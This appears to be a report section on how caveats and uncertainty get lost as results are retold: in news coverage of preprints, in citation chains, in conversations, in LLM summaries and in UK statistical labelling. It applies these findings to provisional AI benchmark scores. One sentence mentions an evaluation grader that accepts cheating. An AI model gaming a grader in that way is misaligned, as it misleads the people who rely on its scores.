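*Communicating Scientific Uncertainty in an Age of COVID-19* (Fleerackers, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2021) examined how online outlets covered preprints in the first months of the pandemic. About half of the stories signalled uncertainty, for instance by calling the study a preprint, unreviewed, preliminary or in need of verification. Outlets rarely used these signals consistently, and much more often described the work simply as "research".

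The survival rate of one half is higher than the 20% in the press-release trial, but the two figures measure different things. A single word such as "preliminary" could count as a signal here, whereas the trial required a statement about cause and effect. The result is consistent with short labels surviving more often, but it doesn't prove that they do. It also doesn't show how much a reader learns from a single surviving word.

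The outlets nearly always linked to the preprints they cited. The large medical preprint servers display a notice that the work is unreviewed, so the warning was still available through the link. But if a story calls the finding "research" and leaves the warning to the linked page, readers have to click to learn that the work is unreviewed.

In *Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic*, van Schalkwyk and Dudek (2022) looked at 80 articles from four South African online outlets. They concluded that the media still needed to use preprints more judiciously, even though guidelines for journalists were available by then.

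Later, journalists seem to have responded by covering fewer preprints. Alperin, Shores and colleagues (2024), in *Stark Decline in Journalists’ Use of Preprints Postpandemic*, counted mentions of preprints in 92 outlets from 2014 to 2023. By December 2023, mentions were 68% below the pre-pandemic trend. The researchers think journalists had become more aware of the risks of covering preprints. Mentions of ordinary journal papers were also 35% below their trend, so some of the fall must have another cause.

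Coverage of preprints on arXiv, the server that hosts most AI papers, did not fall. That estimate is imprecise, and it includes physics and mathematics preprints as well as AI. Public interest in AI also grew quickly in 2023, which could have hidden any new caution among reporters. Still, the data provide no evidence that journalists have applied to AI whatever they learned from medical preprints.

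### Citations

Scientists can fail badly at preserving the qualifications on a result, even though they have more space than journalists and know the subject better. Greenberg (2009) showed this in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* by tracing a single claim through 242 papers and 675 citations. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced by muscle fibres, and injures them, in a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis.

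Ten of the papers contained experimental data that bore directly on the claim. Four, all from one laboratory, supported it, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, from independent laboratories, 28 of the 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this group, even though nobody had published a rebuttal of the other six.

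Greenberg also found that some authors changed the meaning of papers they cited. One study had found no β amyloid or related protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim.

Hypotheses became facts in a similar way. One paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it when stating, without qualification, that the deposits come before other damage. In total, 27 papers described this early build-up as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, with 37 supporting citations. Nine of those citations were to papers that contained nothing about the timing. Here later papers weakened the qualification until it disappeared, and someone who read only the last paper could not have known that the claim had ever been qualified.

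Citations could also hide a source's status. Seven papers cited abstracts, which are short summaries of research, as though they were full papers, so the abstracts' claims appeared to have passed peer review and to have published methods and data behind them. This is the closest parallel to a provisional AI score that reappears in a report as an ordinary result.

Review articles, which summarise other papers, spread the claim without adding data. Greenberg counted every chain of citations supporting it from one paper to the next. By 2007, 636 supportive citations formed 220,553 chains, because each new paper can extend many existing chains at once. One review was part of 63% of the chains, and 95% included at least one of four reviews by a single research group. Authors who relied on those reviews were unlikely to learn about the contrary results.

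Greenberg simulated a citation network in which every paper supporting the claim also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the authorities on the subject, by the same measure that had previously picked out only supportive papers. Citing the contrary evidence would have been enough to make it visible, without new experiments.

Because Greenberg chose a claim that was already widely accepted, the study can't show how common such distortion is. Similar patterns have turned up elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a medical review, reports that 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the lungs mostly cited one another. An article that questioned whether the surgery worked received only two citations.

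A case from outside medicine is more relevant to benchmark scores because it concerns numbers. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) traced claims about irrigation's role in food production and water use through two networks of 764 and 2,926 documents, following some claims back to the 1960s. Its method includes looking for citation chains that end in a document that gives no source for the claim or doesn't make the claim at all. Anyone who follows such a chain back will find neither the original measurement nor its caveats.

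Citation chains of this kind take years to build. The β amyloid network covered 15 years, whereas a new AI model may replace an evaluated one within months. This limits how far a single score can spread through the academic literature, but a report or policy document that quotes the score may stay in use after the model is replaced.

### Conversations

People also hear about results from colleagues and friends. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier recreated this process with 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. That person then discussed triclosan with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. None of the participants knew much about triclosan beforehand.

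The researchers transcribed the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information. In one chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them. Thirteen reached the next conversation, and three reached the end, all distorted. The participants also introduced seven new ones, two of which survived. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the start. After that, each piece of information had about a one-in-five chance of disappearing at each retelling. At that rate, only about a third would survive five more retellings.

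Moussaïd and colleagues found no significant difference in how quickly different kinds of information disappeared. Caveats weren't among the categories, so the experiment can't show whether people lose them faster than other details. Even if people don't, caveats can still be lost when most details are.

Opinions about the risk survived better than the facts. Critical statements about triclosan lasted longer than reassuring ones, and people who thought it more dangerous tended to pass on a more alarming message. Their listeners then shifted their own views a little under halfway towards the slant of the message they heard. A listener near the end of a chain could therefore form a strong impression of the risk after hearing almost none of the evidence.

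These participants spoke from memory, but people who share AI results online can forward the original chart or copy the text. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how people pass on results in meetings than on social media.

### AI summaries

An AI model summarising a paper can leave out details that limit a finding, even though it has the text in front of it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They tested all ten on 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also on 100 full medical articles.

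They counted a conclusion as broad if it replaced a claim about a specific group or quantity with a claim about a whole category, put a past result into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. In one example, a trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them, leaving out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

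The next table covers the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had a broad conclusion. Each score is the number of summaries with a broad conclusion minus 20, so a score of 80 would mean that every summary was broad.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – |
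| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – |

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they didn't test that explanation. Setting the model's randomness to zero reduced the odds by 76%, but ordinary chatbot users often can't change that setting.

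Human experts did much better. For the 100 full articles, the researchers also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service in which specialists write for doctors. These were not significantly broader than the articles. In this comparison, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries. The specialists are a demanding standard, since neither their role nor their audience rewards hype. Judging by the 2011 releases, the models would probably have compared less badly with university press offices.

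The test was also strict. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counted as broadening a conclusion, though many readers would hardly notice the difference. The broader summaries often kept words such as "may" and "suggests". Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the original texts but did not check which conclusions the evidence justified, so a broader conclusion was not necessarily false. Utrecht University's press release about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, strengthened the finding by saying that the models produced "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% was the result for one model with one prompt, and it counted broader conclusions rather than inaccurate ones.

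The main lesson for AI evaluation results is that models may broaden a result's scope when they repeat it. A model that turns a finding about one group of patients into a finding about a disease might also turn "half of these software tasks" into "software work". The study didn't test that, or how often models omit a confidence interval or the word "preliminary". Its newest models date from early 2025, so it can't show how the models of late 2026 behave. Most of the newer models it tested did worse than the older ones, but the Claude models did consistently better, so the problem isn't inevitable.

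A more recent test suggests that some of the overconfidence in AI summaries comes from the text the model receives. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had one language model judge how strongly different parts of a paper stated its main result. In some fields, the result usually seemed stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, where authors tend to put their qualifications. The sample covered only a small set of journals from one publisher. Many papers are behind paywalls, and an AI system that can read only the abstract could summarise it accurately and still sound too certain. AI evaluation reports can create the same problem by putting the score in the introduction and the limitations in an appendix.

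### AI assistants and official statistics

People increasingly ask an AI assistant for a number without opening the document it came from. In July 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental publisher of economic and social statistics, warned that an assistant may give an official figure without the period it refers to, the footnote marking it as revised, the notes on method, or even the name of the institution that produced it. The OECD concluded that the quality of a statistic now depends on the whole chain between producer and user, and that statistical offices should monitor how their figures are reworded after publication.

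The OECD made this argument without measuring how often revision footnotes disappear. Its strongest evidence comes from a 2025 study of scientific papers by Thelwall and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted articles thirty times each. A retraction is about the most serious warning a journal can issue, but none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned one. The OECD doesn't say which version of ChatGPT the researchers used, and a newer assistant that searches the web might do better.

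The OECD also cites a test in which an AI system retrieved answers correctly 90.7% of the time from well-structured policy text and 85.6% from a less structured collection. The gap is modest, and differences in content might explain part of it. If structure is the cause, publishers can improve retrieval by structuring their text better.

A retraction usually appears as a separate notice after the article is already in circulation, so an AI model may have been trained on the article, or on papers that cite it, but not on the notice. Corrections to AI scores can be missed in the same way. A page that still gives METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.6 may be an accurate copy of the original, but an assistant that reads only that page will miss the correction.

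## Do readers act on the warnings that reach them?

A warning that reaches readers helps only if it changes what they think or do. Researchers test this by showing people a figure with or without a warning, then asking how certain it seems, how much they trust it and its source, and sometimes what they would do with it. The experiments below used figures on health, wildlife, migration and the economy, not AI test scores, so they suggest how people might respond to a warning on a benchmark result, but not how strongly.

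### A range or a sentence

The best-known experiments are in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which tested 4,249 people online in four rounds. In one round, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw a best estimate, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed. Some also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Others instead read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

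| Average rating | No warning | Range | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number (1 to 7) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The sentence lowered readers' trust in the number by a full point and their trust in its writers by about a third of a point. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.2 points, which could be chance, and did not lower trust in the writers.

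When the researchers combined all four rounds, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. In a randomly chosen pair of people, one who saw a warning and one who didn't, the person who didn't would trust the number more about 54% of the time if the warning was a range and about 65% of the time if it was a sentence. If warnings had no effect, this would be 50%. The sentence also lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range had no measurable effect on it.

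People noticed the range but took little notice of its width. In another round, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, and people found the number about equally uncertain each time. Changing "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot" made no clear difference either. The researchers suspect that people couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow without something to compare it with. The widest range went only about 10% either side of the estimate, so the finding may not hold for an interval as wide as METR's, which runs from 6 to 98 hours.

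Single words had even less effect. Adding "estimated" or "around" before a figure didn't make it seem any more uncertain than the bare figure. Giving a range with no best estimate did make the number seem more uncertain, but it also lowered readers' trust in the number by about half a point. METR could have published "somewhere between 2 and 20 hours" without a central figure, but this result suggests that readers would have trusted it less.

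The researchers also ran a test on the BBC News website in October 2019, in a story about UK unemployment. Readers saw the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people in the final sample, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain (3.56 against 3.31). Their trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist did not measurably change. The participants had chosen to click on a survey, and about three-quarters were men. When journalists updated the story, every reader got the version without a warning for 49 minutes, and the researchers had to discard 163 responses.

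Larger samples have given similar results. In the first months of the pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A sentence that described the uncertainty without numbers lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, the sentence lowered trust in the number but not in the source.

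### Why a range costs so little

Van der Bles and colleagues recommend giving a best estimate followed by a range, because that format reduces trust the least. This may be partly because readers give the range little weight. In the UK study by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a figure of 555 deaths a day with a range of 439 to 698 thought it no more uncertain than did people who saw 555 alone. An exploratory analysis by van der Bles and colleagues suggests that warnings lower trust in a number by making it seem more uncertain. If so, a warning that readers take into account will nearly always reduce their trust in the number somewhat.

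That isn't necessarily bad, because someone who had never considered that an unemployment figure might be wrong has good reason to trust it a little less after learning its margin of error. A loss of trust in the publisher's honesty or competence would be more worrying, but the evidence on ranges is reassuring on that point. However, none of these experiments asked people to make a decision, so they can't show whether seeing a range changes what people do.

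### Labels for the quality of the evidence

A range can leave out flaws in the method behind a number, as the Household Pulse survey showed. Researchers call doubts about the underlying evidence "indirect uncertainty". *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review by several of the same researchers, notes that official statisticians usually leave indirect uncertainty to caveats, which their audiences may not read or understand. A maturity label on an AI score mostly concerns indirect uncertainty, so experiments on evidence quality are a better guide to how the label would work than experiments on ranges.

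Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, ran two randomised trials with 2,140 US adults. The participants saw a graphic showing that eye protection appeared to cut the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%. Some versions rated the quality of the evidence "high" or "low". The second trial also included a version with no rating.

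| Stated quality of evidence | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness | Intention to wear eye protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |
| None given | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| High | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |

Participants scored trust and perceived effectiveness out of seven. A "low" rating of the evidence significantly reduced both scores compared with no rating, while a "high" rating did not significantly raise either. The researchers concluded that people treat unrated evidence as if it were good. That is slightly too strong, because the unrated group's scores were only about two-thirds of the way from the "low" group's to the "high" group's. The researchers acknowledge that people might instead start from a neutral view and react more strongly to bad news than to good. In either case, a publisher who leaves out a "low" rating gets more trust than the evidence deserves.

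The effect on intentions was weaker. In the first trial, people who saw a "low" rating were 0.38 points less willing to wear eye protection than people who saw a "high" rating. In the second, the gap was 0.24 points and could have been chance, and people who saw "low" were about as willing as people who saw no rating. A label can therefore make people trust a claim less without changing their plans much. That is sometimes sensible. Eye protection is cheap and might help, so a person can doubt the evidence and still wear it, but a company choosing an AI model for medical advice has more to lose by acting on a weak result.

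Readers seem to respond to a vague label about the quality of evidence much as they do to one that says the quality is low. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, showed 6,489 people in the UK an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. Some of them also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain and "could be high or could be low". In one study, this lowered trust by 0.36 standard deviations compared with no statement. It also lowered willingness to use the figure by 0.33 standard deviations, averaged over people's own decisions and what they thought the government should do. In a later study, the vague statement and a plain "low" had similar effects, even though evidence that might be good is better than evidence known to be poor.

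Unlike the second eye-protection trial, these studies found an effect on decisions, but only on what people said they would do. Participants were also asked how much weight they would give the figure, which is a closer measure of trust than whether people wear goggles.

The 2022 studies also tested whether it helped to explain why the quality of the evidence was low. Some participants read that it was low because experts disagreed or because there was a lack of data, while others read only that it was low. Schneider and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups in trust or in willingness to use the figure, so a publisher shouldn't expect an explanation to restore trust lost by labelling the evidence low quality. An explanation may still help a buyer decide whether to wait for a retest, since that decision depends on knowing what is wrong with the evidence and what would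 improve it. The researchers didn't ask whether participants understood either of these things.

### Early estimates of economic growth

Of the figures in these experiments, official economic statistics are the most like provisional AI scores, because their publishers expect to revise them. In 2014 the economist Charles Manski argued in *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics* that agencies usually publish a single number with no measure of error. Users may then take the number as exact, or misjudge the size of the error. Significance's *How to communicate the uncertainty in economic statistics* adds that agencies may acknowledge error in their methods documents but typically don't say how large it is, and that news releases barely mention it.

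Manski later made a similar complaint about research on public policy. *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* (2019) uses the phrase "incredible certitude", meaning certainty that nobody should believe, for exact predictions that rest on limited data and unsupported assumptions.

A VoxEU column explains the three kinds of uncertainty that Manski wants agencies to report. Transitory uncertainty shrinks as more data arrive, as with an early estimate of growth. Permanent uncertainty doesn't shrink, because it comes from flaws in data collection, such as people not answering a survey. Conceptual uncertainty is about what the number means. In an AI evaluation, unfinished runs would cause transitory uncertainty, a grader that accepts cheating would cause permanent uncertainty until someone fixed it, and doubts about whether the test measures the right skill would be conceptual. Agencies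 have standard methods for measuring sampling error, but Manski accepts that the other errors are much harder to quantify.

Galvão and Mitchell (2022), in *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, tested how the UK public reads early estimates of gross domestic product (GDP), the size of the economy. They surveyed over 3,000 adults in 2018, when the latest official estimate showed growth of 1.5%, and over 4,000 in 2020, when it showed a fall of 21.7%. A control group saw something close to the usual press release from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Other groups saw added words such as "about", a notice that the estimate was likely to be revised, a range, or a picture such as a shaded bell curve. For the ranges and pictures, the researchers assumed from past experience that later revisions would have a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

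The control group did expect some error in the published growth figure, so Manski's first worry was mostly unfounded. His second was justified, because people were poor at judging the size of the error. On average, they thought there was about a 50% chance that growth was exactly the published figure. With revisions of the size the researchers assumed, the chance of a published figure of 1.5% staying the same to one decimal place is only about 5%. When asked how high or low growth could be without surprising them, people in the control group gave a range that averaged 2.7 percentage points in 2018 and 12.6 in 2020.

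Ranges and bell curves helped readers judge the uncertainty, but verbal warnings mostly did not. In 2018 the bell curve made the ranges people gave wider, and in 2020 the numerical formats made them much narrower. Both changes moved people towards the researchers' estimate. A general caution such as "this figure is uncertain" could not do that, because it pushes everyone in the same direction. The improvement was small, though. Galvão and Mitchell asked people for the chance that growth lay within 0.3 points of the estimate. The right answer was about 30%, but only about 10% of the control group chose it from seven options, fewer than if they had guessed at random. The range and the bell curve raised that share by 3 to 7 points, so most people still got it wrong.

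The 2020 answers may also have been more reasonable than they look. Galvão and Mitchell used the same figure of 0.8 points in both years, although they noted that the pandemic would probably lead to larger revisions. A margin based on past revisions can be too narrow when conditions change, such as when a new AI model is too capable for an old test to measure well.

Numerical formats helped most among people who had heard of the ONS, trusted it and knew what GDP was. Among people without these advantages, the verbal warnings made estimates of the error worse. Readers of AI evaluation results also vary in what they know, and a format that works for other evaluators may do little for someone who doesn't know what the benchmark is.

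None of the warnings made people significantly more likely to blame revisions on mistakes or vested interests. Galvão and Mitchell concluded that openness did not reduce trust in the ONS. But they asked directly about trust only before showing people the GDP figures. Afterwards they asked why the ONS revises its estimates, and someone could believe the revisions are honest but still trust its numbers less. The UK statistics regulator has pressed for more openness anyway. Humpherson says in *Ed Humpherson reflects on why communicating uncertainty is a constant challenge* that it asked the ONS to improve how it presents early GDP estimates and their uncertainty.

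### When openness costs trust

The evidence that openness does little harm comes mainly from ranges placed next to a best estimate. It covers several countries and subjects, and includes a live news site as well as online surveys. The notice about revisions that Galvão and Mitchell tested also did no visible harm, even though it was purely verbal. This might be because, unlike "could be higher or lower", it gave an ordinary reason for the figure to change. But Galvão and Mitchell measured trust very differently, so their result is only loosely comparable with those for the other verbal warnings.

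The case that disclosing uncertainty reduces trust rests mainly on warnings that don't say how large the uncertainty is and on labels that call the evidence low-quality or uncertain. But ranges can also reduce trust. Kerr and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range, instead of a single number, had less trust in scientists generally. In their own 12-country study, the range reduced trust in the number more in South Korea than elsewhere, and they couldn't explain why.

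People's existing beliefs may also affect how they react to warnings. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that a warning reduces trust more among people whose beliefs the evidence supports, perhaps because they see no need for the caveat. Van der Bles and colleagues had found, in the migration round of their experiments, that people for and against immigration reacted to warnings in much the same way. The two results don't strictly conflict, because a person's attitude to immigration doesn't determine whether a particular figure confirms their beliefs. If the pattern applies to AI, a caveat on a record score would reduce trust more among people who already expected rapid progress, and they may be the most likely to share the score.

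Most of these experiments measured trust right after a single reading, so they don't show how trust changes if a provisional result is later revised. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that some experts think health agencies lost public trust in the pandemic because officials sounded too sure and the evidence then shifted.

In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty protects trust when a finding later changes. In their study, 800 people read an invented statement from a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, with or without an admission of uncertainty. The researchers concluded that the admission did protect trust, but the participants weren't a representative sample, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

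Stedtnitz and co-authors found similar partial protection for an imaginary vaccine. Giving people a confidence interval at the start didn't weaken their belief in the figures or their willingness to be vaccinated. When the vaccine performed worse than expected, but still within the interval, people who had seen the interval lost less confidence in the vaccine.

METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 also stayed within the original interval, but METR was correcting a mistake, and participants in the vaccine experiment were not told of one. Readers may forgive an error less easily than a revision they were warned about.

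### When every result carries a warning

Even if openness does little harm, marking every result "preliminary" to be safe can't help readers tell weak results from strong ones. Suppose a laboratory publishes 100 scores, and 20 of them later change enough to matter. If it marks all 100, each marked score has a 20% chance of changing. If it marks only 25, and 15 of those later change, a marked score has a 60% chance of changing and an unmarked one about 7%.

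Galvão and Mitchell's own paper carries the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's blanket notice, which describes the bank's working papers as "preliminary materials" that may not have had formal editorial review. Yet this paper is a revised version, in which Galvão and Mitchell thank an editor and two anonymous referees. A reader can't tell from the notice whether a paper in the series has been reviewed or is a first draft.

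Overuse can weaken words in the same way. The ONS calls its GDP figures "estimates", and the experiments on single words suggest that readers don't take the term as a warning. Overuse might be the reason, or the word may just be too weak. The experiments can't show which, because each participant saw only one text. To find out whether people stop noticing a warning, researchers would have to show the same people many results marked with it over weeks or months.

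Marking fewer results can also mislead readers. In the invented example, five of the 75 unmarked scores still change, and the eye-protection trial suggests that readers would trust those five too much. Readers also can't tell whether the publisher checked an unmarked result and found it sound, or never checked it. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people who have come to expect a quality rating might be suspicious when one is missing, but their participants had no such expectation, and most people reading AI scores today don't either.

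## How do statistical agencies label statistics still in development?

Statistical agencies also publish figures before they have finished testing the method, and they have written rules for labelling them. An agency is meant to apply the label when testing begins, tell users what it is testing, and remove the label when testing ends. If agencies follow these rules, users can infer that a statistic without the label is not still being tested. Two British cases, one about employment and one about gender identity, show how difficult the rules are to follow in practice.

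### What the label means in Europe and the UK

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, labels statistics "experimental" when their method, coverage or consistency across countries is not yet mature. One project, for example, uses Wikipedia as a source on visits to UNESCO World Heritage sites. Eurostat always applies this label to such figures and publishes detailed notes on the methods alongside them. It also archives the experimental statistics it has discontinued.

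The European Central Bank (ECB) uses the label "experimental" for data "whose quality is somewhat lower than that of other ECB statistics" (*Experimental data*). A dataset may get this label because countries define the subject differently, it covers too little of the euro area (less than 80%, for example), its concepts or methods fall short, or its estimates depend on substantial assumptions. The ECB still considers these data reliable enough to use in monetary policy. Some may stay experimental permanently because better source data don't exist or would cost too much.

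The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which checks official statistics against a code of practice, sets the rules for the label "official statistics in development". Its *Guidance on producing official statistics in development* (2023) calls the label temporary and reserves it for statistics that are still being developed and evaluated.

So agencies can use the same word to mean different things. If a series covered three-quarters of an economy and would never cover more, the ECB could leave it marked as experimental permanently because its quality is lower. Under the UK rules, the producer would finish testing and decide whether the series was good enough to keep. If it was, the producer would remove the label and describe the gap in coverage in the text.

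### How a statistic enters and leaves the UK scheme

UK official statistics come in three kinds. Accredited official statistics have passed an assessment by the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR). Plain official statistics have not, though their producers are still expected to follow the Code of Practice for Statistics. The third kind is still being developed and is labelled "official statistics in development". According to the Government Analysis Function's *Publishing official statistics in development* (2019), the producer alone decides when to apply and remove this label. Only OSR can grant or remove accreditation.

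*Official Statistics in Development*, OSR's policy, reserves the label for cases where users have to know about the development to interpret the figures properly, so small changes to an existing statistic don't need it. A producer trying out a new method should first publish its findings as research. OSR wants the figures to become official statistics in development only when the producer is content that they are "an acceptable representation of the subject being measured". If they never reach that point, OSR tells the producer to leave them as research or stop.

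ONS, the UK's main producer of official statistics, gives three good reasons to publish statistics still in development: users can help judge their quality, users can get used to a new version of a familiar statistic, and the figures may already be useful. ONS adds the condition that users understand what kind of figures they are.

A producer using the label must publish two documents. The first, at the start of the release, describes the methods, the quality of the figures and how users can take part. The second is a plan that sets out who is doing the work, why it is needed, what it covers and when it should finish. The plan must also give the criteria the producer will use to decide whether the statistics are good enough. These criteria may be the most valuable part of the plan, because they commit the producer to a standard before the results are in. The timetable can run to several years,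 and the producer can revise it if it does so openly.

In *Deciding when to stop using the label*, OSR sets out three choices for the producer at the end of a development period. The producer can adopt the figures as official statistics and explain why they are good enough. It can stop producing them because they are too poor or don't meet the need. Or, if the evidence is inconclusive or the method needs more work, it can continue development and say how much further testing it plans.

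The third choice could let a producer postpone a decision forever, so OSR also rules out using the label indefinitely. It adds that some producers have used the label to mark poor-quality statistics, and that this "is not appropriate". OSR's earlier guidance, *Experimental statistics*, already contained both rules, so the misuse predates the label's current name.

OSR's ban on using the label to mark poor quality is hard to apply because OSR also wants the label to alert users to greater uncertainty. The two instructions are compatible if "poor" means unfit for use. Unfit figures shouldn't be published as official statistics at all, but usable ones may still be uncertain while the work continues. However, a member of the public who sees the words "in development" can't tell that the figures have already met a minimum standard.

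### Why the UK dropped "experimental"

The UK changed its label for statistics still in development from "experimental statistics" to "official statistics in development" in September 2023. A review by the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) had recommended a clearer term, and respondents to a later consultation supported the idea. *Clarifying National Statistics* describes how OSR chose the new wording.

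The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) and Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) tested seven labels, including "official statistics in testing", "statistics under development" and the existing "experimental statistics". ONS researchers interviewed six users individually. OSR staff interviewed eight outside stakeholders, all of whom they already knew through their work. Twenty-one analysts from government departments discussed the material in four groups. The interviewers asked what people understood by each label and how confident they would feel using statistics that carried it.

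Participants tended to prefer labels containing the word "official", and they preferred "development" to "testing". OSR concluded that users found the new label clear. Researchers can learn from six interviews that a phrase confuses people, but not how many members of the public would understand it, and 21 of the 35 participants were government analysts. The tests also didn't measure whether people would use a figure differently after seeing the label. By comparison, the experiments on ranges and verbal warnings involved thousands of people.

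OSR also reports "a strong view that the label should not be used to flag poor quality", without saying which participants held it. Producers and users may want different things here. In the same tests, OSR showed people a notice for statistics that no longer met its code. Analysts found the notice passive and negative. Users liked it more, but wanted it to make clear that the figures were still good enough to use.

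Participants were least impressed by a statement in which producers said they followed the code and had reviewed their own statistics. They asked for evidence of how the producers had done this. An AI laboratory that reports having checked its own benchmark score might get the same reaction.

### The Labour Force Survey

ONS uses the Labour Force Survey (LFS) to estimate how many people are in work, unemployed, or neither working nor looking for work. The survey's response rate fell from 47.9% in the summer of 2013 to 14.6% in the summer of 2023, according to a written answer to Parliament by the Treasury minister Tulip Siddiq (*Labour Force Survey*, 2024).

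In October 2023 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) stopped publishing estimates from its Labour Force Survey. For the next few months it produced experimental estimates by applying growth rates from tax and benefit records to earlier survey results. The Office for Statistics Regulation removed the survey estimates' accreditation in November. ONS resumed publishing the survey estimates on 13 February 2024, with new weights and the label "official statistics in development".

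ONS could defend that use of the label. It had stopped publishing when it no longer trusted the figures, as the rules require, and it had a real programme of improvement, which included more interviewers, face-to-face visits, better rewards for taking part and a larger sample. But the LFS was labelled only because its response rate had fallen and its quality had suffered. Siddiq cited the label in the same answer as the quality concerns and the advice to be cautious. In practice, the label was used to warn people about poor quality, which OSR says it shouldn't be.

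Users also couldn't tell from the label what to be cautious about. The regulator, OSR, found in its *Review of re-introduced LFS-derived Labour Market Statistics* (2024) that words like "volatility" and "caution" gave users too little information. ONS published confidence intervals for the headline figures but not for the age-group figures, which were among those that had become noisier. Its explanations of the survey's problems were also scattered across its website.

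The label stayed for two and a half years. OSR's *State of the Statistical System 2026* reports that response was close to its pre-pandemic level by late 2025, but in April 2026 OSR judged the sample too small for detailed regional analysis. In May and June an operational error left the survey short of telephone interviewers, and it lost about 1,200 household interviews, 19% of the total for the affected part of the sample.

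On 11 August 2026 ONS announced that the LFS estimates would become plain official statistics. McKeown and Woolford (2026), in *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs*, cited the recovery in survey response, which major users such as the Bank of England had recognised. ONS would not ask OSR to accredit the estimates again, preferring to seek accreditation for the survey's online replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey. Allwork.Space's *U.K. Delays Labor Market Survey Overhaul To 2027 After Years Of Data Problems* (2026) reported November 2027 as the most likely date for the switch.

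The letter also removed the label from statistics based on the Annual Population Survey (APS), which combines LFS responses with extra interviews. McKeown and Woolford acknowledged that the APS had quality problems of its own, because ONS had cut its extra sample and its interviewers, and promised separate advice on these in September. The APS figures therefore lost their label mainly because the LFS had recovered, and before users had the advice they would need in place of the label.

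This is a weakness in the UK rule as well as in how ONS applied it. If a label means only that work is under way, a mediocre statistic that nobody plans to improve will carry no label, and any warning has to come from the quality information published with the figures. The ECB's version of the label would still apply to such a statistic.

### Suspended, then cancelled

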